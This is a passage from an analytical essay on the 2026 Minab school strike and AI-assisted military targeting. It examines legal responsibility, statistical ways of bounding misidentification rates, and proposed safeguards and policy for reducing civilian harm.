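Most of the early accounts blamed people and data. The preliminary inquiry attributed the strike to a "common – but sometimes devastating – human error in wartime," as quoted in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), Marta Bo, an international law researcher, also thought that human error was the key factor and that Claude was unlikely to have been the primary cause.

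Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, accept that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence. They argue that AI turned that intelligence into operational decisions at unprecedented speed and scale and, by removing delays, left people fewer chances to doubt or check it. They also argue that reviewers increasingly ratify what the software presents, through an interface that hides where the data came from.

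Some of Woodcock and Dorsey's evidence supports the other side at least as well. They cite a former target analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, who said in a Sky documentary that the agency's rules required staff to recheck developed targets every three to five years, but that records went unreviewed for years and leaders considered this acceptable. This failure could happen without AI. They also write that Grok generated 2,000 of the targets struck within 96 hours, but the government's court filing does not establish this.

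Still, their argument can be put as a but-for question, which is whether the strike would have happened without Maven. Suppose that staff without Maven could have prepared only half as many targets before the war. They might then have left an old naval building that nobody considered urgent off the list, in which case the software would have been a cause of the strike even if it reproduced every record accurately. But staff in a hurry might also have listed the building without Maven, because it already had an entry they could use. Planning records could show which is more likely. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. If that report is right, the software did more than fail to raise an alert, but we still don't know which part of Maven was responsible.

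The two views of Minab are compatible. But Woodcock and Dorsey also claim that AI makes such strikes more likely in general, and a single strike can't settle a claim about rates. They make a good case that the danger exists, but they don't compare AI-assisted targeting with targeting done without AI.

### Who is legally responsible?

Causing a strike is different from being legally responsible for it. The crew that launched the missile was a but-for cause of the strike but had no way to see the schoolyard. But an officer who skipped a required check may have broken the law even if the check would have missed the error. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* treats a failure to take all reasonable measures to verify a target as a violation in its own right. The language model can't be a defendant, though it may have been a cause. JusticeInfo's *AI, international law, and the Minab test*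 notes that no rule of the law of armed conflict specifically addresses the lawfulness of AI, so the general rules apply.

The case for holding the state responsible is fairly strong. In *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, Boothby (2026) concludes that the attack appears to have breached the bans on attacking civilians and civilian objects, which he considers binding even on countries that never joined the First Additional Protocol. Just Security agrees that a target must actually be military, but points out that the United States accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief that it is. Even by that standard, the belief is hard to defend, because the school was a fixed building whose playground had been visible in public images for years.

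Criminal guilt requires more. Not every violation of the law of armed conflict is a war crime, as Rona (2026), in *The Iranian School Strike*, explains, and the crime of attacking civilians requires intent. Lawyers disagree about how that applies here:

- Just Security thinks an error from an old database falls well short of intent, if nobody involved knew that the building was a school.
- Bo argues that gross failures to verify a target can be evidence of intent or recklessness, and that these failures were so obvious that it would be difficult to deny at least a conscious acceptance of the risk.
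- Lawfare also holds that people who acted recklessly enough may be guilty of a war crime.
- A UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was one, according to EconoTimes.

CNN later reported that commanders bypassed warnings about old data, which supports Bo's earlier argument for recklessness. But those warnings concerned only the age of the data, so the argument for intent remains weak on the public evidence.

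Charging senior officers for their subordinates' conduct would also be difficult. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, a military commander can be responsible for subordinates' crimes that the commander should have known about, but an honest mistake is not such a crime. The United States has also not joined the court. Just Security considers dereliction of duty under American military law a more realistic charge, because it requires only that a person had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and negligently failed to perform it. This charge applies only to uniformed personnel, so a civilian who maintained the database could not be charged with it.

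Software could affect these judgments in either direction. Bo writes that such platforms can flag old data and prompt further checks, in which case failing to set them up properly would itself breach the duty to take precautions. It is unclear whether the version of Maven in use before the Minab strike could flag old data. Woodcock and Dorsey fear that fast, automated targeting will become normal and that courts will come to accept more mistakes as reasonable.

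Suppliers such as Palantir are even harder to hold liable. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from many claims over faulty designs if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier had disclosed the dangers it knew about. A dispute over targeting software could therefore depend largely on whether the supplier told the military what its product did not check.

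### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers and lawyers argue that AI creates a responsibility gap. A machine may cause a death that its operator did not intend and its developer could not foresee. Blaming either would then be unfair, and blaming the machine would be pointless, so nobody is held responsible for the death.

The argument is strongest for weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. With decision-support systems, a person still approves each target, and Just Security insists that this person must remain accountable. The commander who introduces the system can also foresee that it will make some mistakes, even without knowing which ones. A state can breach its obligations even if no individual committed a crime. Woodcock and Dorsey conclude that AI makes legal responsibility harder to assign but does not remove it.

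These replies are more convincing about responsibility in general than about criminal punishment. A reviewer with 20 seconds per target is formally responsible for the decision but has little control over it. Criminal law also often depends on what one person knew, and in a large organisation that knowledge can be spread across many people. An analyst knew about the Minab school in 2019, but the people who approved the strike may not have known. That gap arose without a language model, but a model could widen it by leaving a warning out of a summary, so that the reviewer is unaware of the danger.

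Bo suggests better logging of decisions, including audit trails that are hard to alter. A good log would show whether a warning disappeared in the database, in the model's summary or on the reviewer's screen. Investigators could then tell whether the reviewer ignored the warning or never received it.

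## Setting a limit on the risk

It may be impossible to know the exact rate of wrongful strikes, but a force can try to show that the rate is below some limit, or bound, such as 1 in 1,000. The bound means little unless the tester also states what counts as an error, which targets the bound covers and how confident the tester is in it. It applies only to the version of the system tested, under conditions similar to those of the test.

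### What an error-free test proves

Suppose a team runs n target folders through the whole chain, from the model to the final approval, and finds no wrongful approvals. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Showing with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without an error. If the rate were higher, a test of that length would produce at least one error more than 95 percent of the time.

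Even that is a weak assurance in a large campaign. With 13,000 targets, as in the first 38 days of the Iran war, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 13 wrongful strikes on average, and about 4 percent of such campaigns would have 20 or more by chance. To lower the limit to one expected wrongful strike, the team would need about 39,000 error-free trials.

The formula assumes independent trials. If the team runs 100 folders 30 times each, it has 3,000 results but only 100 different situations. A standard correction divides the number of results by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per folder and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same folder. With a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 results are equivalent to about 194 independent trials, and the limit rises from 0.1 to about 1.5 percent.

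Repeated attempts to pass can also make a test misleading. If a system's true error rate is 1 in 1,000, it has a 5 percent chance of getting through 3,000 trials without an error. A supplier who submits five versions with that error rate has a 23 percent chance that at least one passes. The tester should report every attempt and use new folders after each repair.

### When the test finds errors

Most large tests will find some errors. The exact binomial limit handles these by finding the rate at which the chance of seeing k errors or fewer is 5 percent:

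Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials fail. The results for 3,000 trials are:

| Errors in 3,000 trials | Observed rate | 95% upper limit | Wrongful strikes at that limit, 13,000 targets | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 with this many errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% | 13 | 3,000 |
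| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% | 21 | 4,700 |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% | 34 | 7,800 |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.56% | 73 | 17,000 |

With three errors, the observed rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, but the test can't rule out a rate 2.6 times as high. A supplier would probably quote the observed rate, so a commander deciding whether the system is safe enough should ask for that upper limit.

### Rare categories need their own samples

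Even a low limit on the overall error rate can allow a high rate in a small group of targets. Buildings converted from military to civilian use are the obvious group to worry about after the strike on the school in Minab.

Suppose converted buildings make up 1 percent of proposed targets. A random test of 3,000 folders would include about 30 of them. If the chain wrongly approved 5 percent of converted buildings, it would have a 21 percent chance of getting all 30 right. Finding no errors among the 30 would show only that the error rate for converted buildings is probably below 9.5 percent. In a campaign with 13,000 targets, 130 of them converted buildings, an error rate just below that limit could mean up to 12 wrongful strikes on converted buildings alone.

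To show an error rate below 1 percent for this group, the team needs to test about 300 converted buildings and find no errors. It would have to search for these buildings, for instance by comparing old and new satellite images of former bases, because the military's database may not record the conversions.

The more groups a team tests, the more likely it is that at least one limit is too low. With separate 95 percent limits for ten groups, that chance can be 40 percent. Using 99.5 percent confidence for each group reduces it to about 5 percent, but raises the number of error-free cases needed per group from 300 to about 530. A force can't test that many cases for every kind of building, so it has to choose the groups in which a mistake is most likely or would kill the most people.

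### Conformal risk control

These limits describe a system whose settings the force has already chosen. With conformal risk control, the force instead starts by choosing the average error it will accept, and the method finds a setting that keeps the expected error below that level.

Suppose a program gives each building a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be military, and puts those that reach a threshold on a list for human review. Analysts first collect n calibration cases, which are buildings whose real use they have established independently. An error is a civilian building that reaches the threshold. Raising the threshold can only reduce the number of errors, which is a condition of the method. The analysts then choose the lowest threshold that satisfies:

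(errors among the calibration cases + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ accepted error rate

The added 1 treats the next building as if it were certain to be an error. With 999 calibration cases and an accepted rate of 1 percent, the choice might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Threshold | Civilian buildings that reach it | (Errors + 1) ÷ 1,000 | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 31 | 3.2% | No |
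| 0.80 | 14 | 1.5% | No |
| 0.90 | 8 | 0.9% | Yes |
| 0.95 | 2 | 0.3% | Yes, but loses more real targets |

The analysts would choose a threshold of 0.90. If the next building comes from the same population as the calibration cases, the chance that it is civilian and still gets onto the list is at most 1 percent. This limit holds even if the program is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, but a poor program needs a higher threshold and finds fewer targets.

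The 1 percent in this guarantee is a share of all the buildings examined, so if only 40 of the 999 reached the threshold, the eight civilian ones would make up 20 percent of the list. The guarantee is also an average over many possible sets of calibration cases, and any one set may contain unusually few errors by chance. With eight errors in 999 cases, the exact binomial upper limit at 95 percent confidence is 1.4 percent, so the true rate at this threshold could well be above 1 percent. A force that wants 95 percent confidence that the rate is at most 1 percent has to use a stricter rule.

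The most serious weakness for military use is the assumption that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Suppose that, at the chosen threshold, the program is wrong about 30 percent of converted buildings and 0.6 percent of all others. If 1 percent of the buildings are converted, the overall error rate is 0.9 percent. Later in the campaign, after the obvious bases are gone, 10 percent of the buildings might be converted. The error rate would then be 3.5 percent, even though the program and threshold had not changed.

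Statisticians can correct for a known change in the mix of cases by giving some calibration cases more weight. But converted buildings are dangerous because the records don't show the conversion, which would also make it hard for analysts to estimate how common such buildings had become. Analysts would also struggle to collect new calibration cases during a war, since routine damage reports don't establish what a building was used for.

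An enemy can break the assumption that new cases resemble the calibration cases by placing decoy vehicles beside civilian buildings or feeding false reports to informants. If the enemy controls the evidence in 5 percent of cases and fools the program every time, the error rate rises from 1 percent to almost 6 percent. Adding more peacetime calibration cases does not protect against this. Conformal risk control is a reasonable way to set a starting threshold, but a force still needs limits that work when the threshold is wrong.

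### The argument for speed

Military leaders can object that operational limits slow targeting and that speed protects their own troops. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI tools help leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react." Klare explains that US officials also value how quickly Maven selects new targets because it stops Iran from rebuilding what it has lost. Al-Monitor (2026) quotes a speaker at a Palantir event who said that cutting the targeting chain from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete.

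The objection is strong when the target is a launcher that may fire or move within minutes, but much weaker for a building that has stood in the same place for ten years. A force can apply most limits only to fixed targets and do much of the checking before a war begins.

### Barring tasks and abstaining

The most direct way to limit the risk is to bar a language model from tasks where its errors are dangerous and hard to notice. A force might let it search for documents and make rough translations, but not decide whether two records describe the same person or write the only summary a reviewer sees.

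The drawbacks of a ban depend on what replaces the model. Analysts who read the original documents need longer for each folder, and an older program may make more errors. In the test on sanctions lists, the language models wrongly merged far fewer records than the rule-based program did. A ban therefore makes sense only if the force has compared the model with the alternative on the same task.

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Under such contracts, a supplier that knows its model is bad at a lawful task can warn the military but can't forbid the use. The decision to ban it then rests with commanders, who are also under pressure to find targets.

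Abstention is a milder limit, in which the model declines to answer and passes the case to a person. A model's stated confidence is often a poor guide to when it should abstain, so the trigger should be something software can check, such as reliance on a single source, conflicting documents or an old record. If the model abstained on one in ten of 500 targets a day, and a person spent half an hour on each, the reviews would take 25 hours a day, or about three extra analysts. If the model abstains much more often, staff may start to click past its warnings.

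The system also needs a safe default for when the model abstains. If it treats "no answer" as "no problem found", an abstention could let a target through with less checking than a wrong answer would have received.

### Expiry dates and a second source

Before the Minab strike, the databases displayed warnings that the information on Iranian targets was old, but commanders could bypass them. If entries had an expiry date, the software would keep an expired entry off strike lists until someone had confirmed the building's use from new evidence. Opening the record or checking that the building still stood would not reset the date.

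Checking every site in a database each year could take fairly little work in peacetime. Suppose the database holds 10,000 fixed sites and an analyst needs half an hour a year to check a recent image of each. That is 5,000 hours, or about three full-time analysts, though new images and difficult cases would require more resources. The workload is heavier when a war makes thousands of neglected entries urgent at once.

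A lock could also keep a force from attacking an air defence site that threatens its aircraft. The force could let a senior officer override the lock by putting their name to a written reason. But if overrides were common, the lock would be just another warning. An attack on a mobile launcher would rarely need an override, because the observation that located the launcher would also be recent evidence of what it was.

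A current record can still be wrong, so a force also needs a second source that doesn't draw on the same database. Reviewers are supposed to look at targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike, but according to Albergotti, they send images for computer comparison only after noticing an anomaly. Software could instead check every fixed target. The Decoder mentions one possibility, an automated comparison with public services such as Google Maps that would flag anomalies for a person to examine.

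An invented example shows the workload. Suppose 1 percent of 13,000 proposed targets are civilian, and the comparison flags 80 percent of these and 2 percent of the others:

| | Civilian | Military | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed targets | 130 | 12,870 | 13,000 |
| Flagged | 104 | 257 | 361 |
| Not flagged | 26 | 12,613 | 12,639 |

More than two-thirds of the flags would be false alarms. But if each flag took half an hour to resolve, all of them would take about 180 hours, or less than five hours a day over 38 days. That is little time to spend for a chance to stop 104 wrongful strikes.

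Public maps can be out of date, and an enemy could register a barracks as a school, so a flag should hold the target for review rather than remove it automatically. Checking targets against these maps would also do little to protect a private house or an unmarked clinic.

### Caps on reviewers' workload

A cap limits how many targets one person may review in a shift. Al-Monitor cites an estimate by CSIS, a think tank, that US forces settled into a pace of 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks of war. If each review takes half an hour, one person can complete 16 in an eight-hour shift. Reviewing 500 targets a day would take 32 people, or 63 if two people had to judge each target separately.

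These are small numbers compared with the cell of more than 2,000 people that handled urgent targets in 2003, so a force could keep the cap and maintain its pace by adding reviewers. People with the right training are hard to find, especially after the Pentagon dismantled its civilian-harm programme. Without them, the cap slows the campaign, and commanders will want to raise it.

A cap can also fail when everyone complies with it. Reviewers may skim and finish early, or a commander may divide the folders among people who can't read satellite images. The force would have to base the cap on exercises that measure how the share of errors reviewers catch changes with their speed, then check the software's logs to confirm that reviewers open the evidence.

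### Audits after strikes

In an audit, people outside the unit choose a random sample of completed strikes and use fresh evidence to establish what each target was, so the audit doesn't delay any strike. The sample has to be random because investigators who look only at scandals and complaints will miss misidentifications that nobody reported.

Even a fairly large audit sets only a loose upper limit on the rate of misidentification. If investigators examine 600 of 13,000 strikes and find no misidentifications, the 95 percent upper limit is 0.5 percent, or 65 strikes. If they find three, the limit rises to about 1.3 percent, or nearly 170 strikes. Audits are therefore better at revealing a serious problem than at proving that a system is very safe. The force could learn more by also taking separate samples of converted buildings and other categories where the risk of error is high.

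The main drawbacks of an investigation are that it takes up skilled staff, who might otherwise be preparing targets, and that it can be embarrassing. Investigators often can't reach a site in enemy territory and may have to rely on images, intercepted calls and local reports. They should count the cases they can't resolve separately, because treating those as correct would make the error rate look lower than it is.

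### When to stop using a system

Audits reduce future harm only if their results can change what the force does. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson proposes that when there is credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the force should automatically stop using the AI system involved for comparable missions. An independent review and a public explanation would follow. He compares this with the "error budget" in software engineering, where a team stops releasing new versions once failures exceed an agreed level.

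The law of war already requires a force to cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes clear that the target isn't military. But that duty applies only to that attack, and the AI system that proposed the target can go on proposing others. The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose advice Hudson cites, has recommended retesting AI systems or suspending them when concerns arise about their reliability, safety or legality.

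Such a rule would have greatly affected the US campaign after Minab. By 11 March, officials had told reporters that the United States was probably responsible, and US forces struck more than 7,000 further targets over the following weeks. Hudson also reports that Maven supported almost all US strikes in Iran, so suspending all of it would have slowed or halted the whole campaign, including strikes on weapons that were firing at American troops. This is the best argument against a broad rule. If people working without the software misidentified more targets, the pause could even have increased the number of wrongful strikes.

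A narrower rule could have suspended only prepared strikes on buildings whose entries were overdue for review. This would have addressed the known fault in the Minab entry and left Maven available for other work.

The trigger for stopping is also difficult to set. Suppose a force tolerates one wrongful strike in 1,000 and stops if it finds four or more in 1,000 strikes. If the true rate is one in 1,000, it will stop needlessly only about 2 percent of the time. If the true rate is five in 1,000, it will stop about 73 percent of the time.

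But this assumes that the force discovers every wrongful strike. If it discovers only one in five, the same rule will detect the higher rate 2 percent of the time. Stopping at the first discovered error raises that to 63 percent, but it also halts an acceptable system 18 percent of the time. A stopping rule is therefore little use without good audits, and a force that doesn't investigate could appear to have the safest system.

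An attack on a correctly identified target can still cause grave incidental harm to civilians, and suspending the software may not correct anything in that case. A rule aimed at misidentification should therefore be triggered by evidence that the target itself was civilian.

### What American rules require

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that Liang says has lacked a clear definition. It also sets up a review process for autonomous weapons.

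The directive is about weapons that can select and engage targets, so it mostly does not cover decision-support systems such as Maven, which presents targets to a person. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* adds that the directive contains no specific testing protocols for AI. A bill in the House of Representatives would extend the directive to mission planning and target selection. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change".

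Two provisions of the defence act for 2026 are partial steps towards limiting the risk. One requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold. The other requires it to tell Congress when it waives Directive 3000.09, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Congress is unlikely to learn much about language models in targeting from the reports on waivers, because a system outside the directive doesn't need a waiver.

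On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The memorandum requires tests for security and reliability, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring, and Small Wars Journal quotes its instruction to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment." These aims could conflict, since one reader could see a test that takes 3,000 folders as a requirement and another could see it as a barrier.

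Congress has been considering stricter rules in the defence bill for 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version would require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt, although the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

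The House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. But Hudson points out that it expressly covers systems that "materially influence" target development and recommendations to attack. Since the Senate provisions focus on autonomous weapons and military AI in general, combining the two would probably govern decision-support systems better than either would alone.

Neither version had become law by the second half of October. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, wrote that the bill had passed the full House but only the committee in the Senate. A week later, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

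Senator Mark Kelly's amendment, the best-known proposal, would prevent the Pentagon from eliminating human involvement in the targeting chain. It could matter a great deal for autonomous weapons, but it may be the least useful proposal against misidentification, because people approved the strike on the Minab school. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House warned, in remarks that Klare quotes, that human approval could become "a mere formality". The proposed records and near-miss reports would do more, because they would supply the data for calculating catch rates. Under the Senate's testing criteria, as Liang describes them, systems should be robust enough to "minimize failures", but the criteria set no maximum error rate.

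### International commitments

By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which isn't legally binding. Kahn and colleagues quote its provision that states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and reduce automation bias. The provision covers decision support as well as weapons, so it is broader than Directive 3000.09.

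UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons have produced similar language. Under a draft from May 2025, states are to take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". But even a binding agreement on autonomous weapons might not cover software that only recommends targets.

Both texts identify a real danger but don't specify how a country would show that it had dealt with it. A country could give every reviewer an hour of training and claim to have complied. Requiring each country to measure how often its reviewers catch errors, both before and after the training, would be more informative, even if the results stayed secret from other governments.

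### Changes after the Minab strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*, which follows Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more public information to the process and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

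These changes address the right problems. Public information could provide the second source that was missing at Minab, and fresh reviews could catch old entries. In a statement Erfan quotes, Palantir described the new function as looking for facts that would "disqualify a target". Looking for such facts is useful because it works against confirmation bias.

Maven still can't correct the military's official databases by itself, and for good reason: software that could rewrite them might also replace correct entries with wrong ones. But if nobody updates the database after an error is flagged in Maven, people using other tools may not see the correction, as happened with the analyst's note about the school in 2019.

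No measurements of the changes' effects are public. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on Maven's performance in the war, and later accounts of the new functions give no catch rate or false-alarm rate. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that the company was emphasising civilian protection by November.

The Pentagon could test the changes without waiting for another war. It could take a copy of the databases as they stood in February 2026, find 300 converted buildings and 300 still in military use, and run both the old and new versions of Maven on them. The test should exclude the school at Minab, because the developers knew about it when they designed the changes. The results would show how many converted buildings each version flagged and how many false alarms it raised.

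The test would also have to include the people who receive the flags. If Maven flags 80 percent of converted buildings and commanders override half of those flags, only 40 percent of the buildings are safe. Reviewers might check less carefully if they expected Maven to find every old record.
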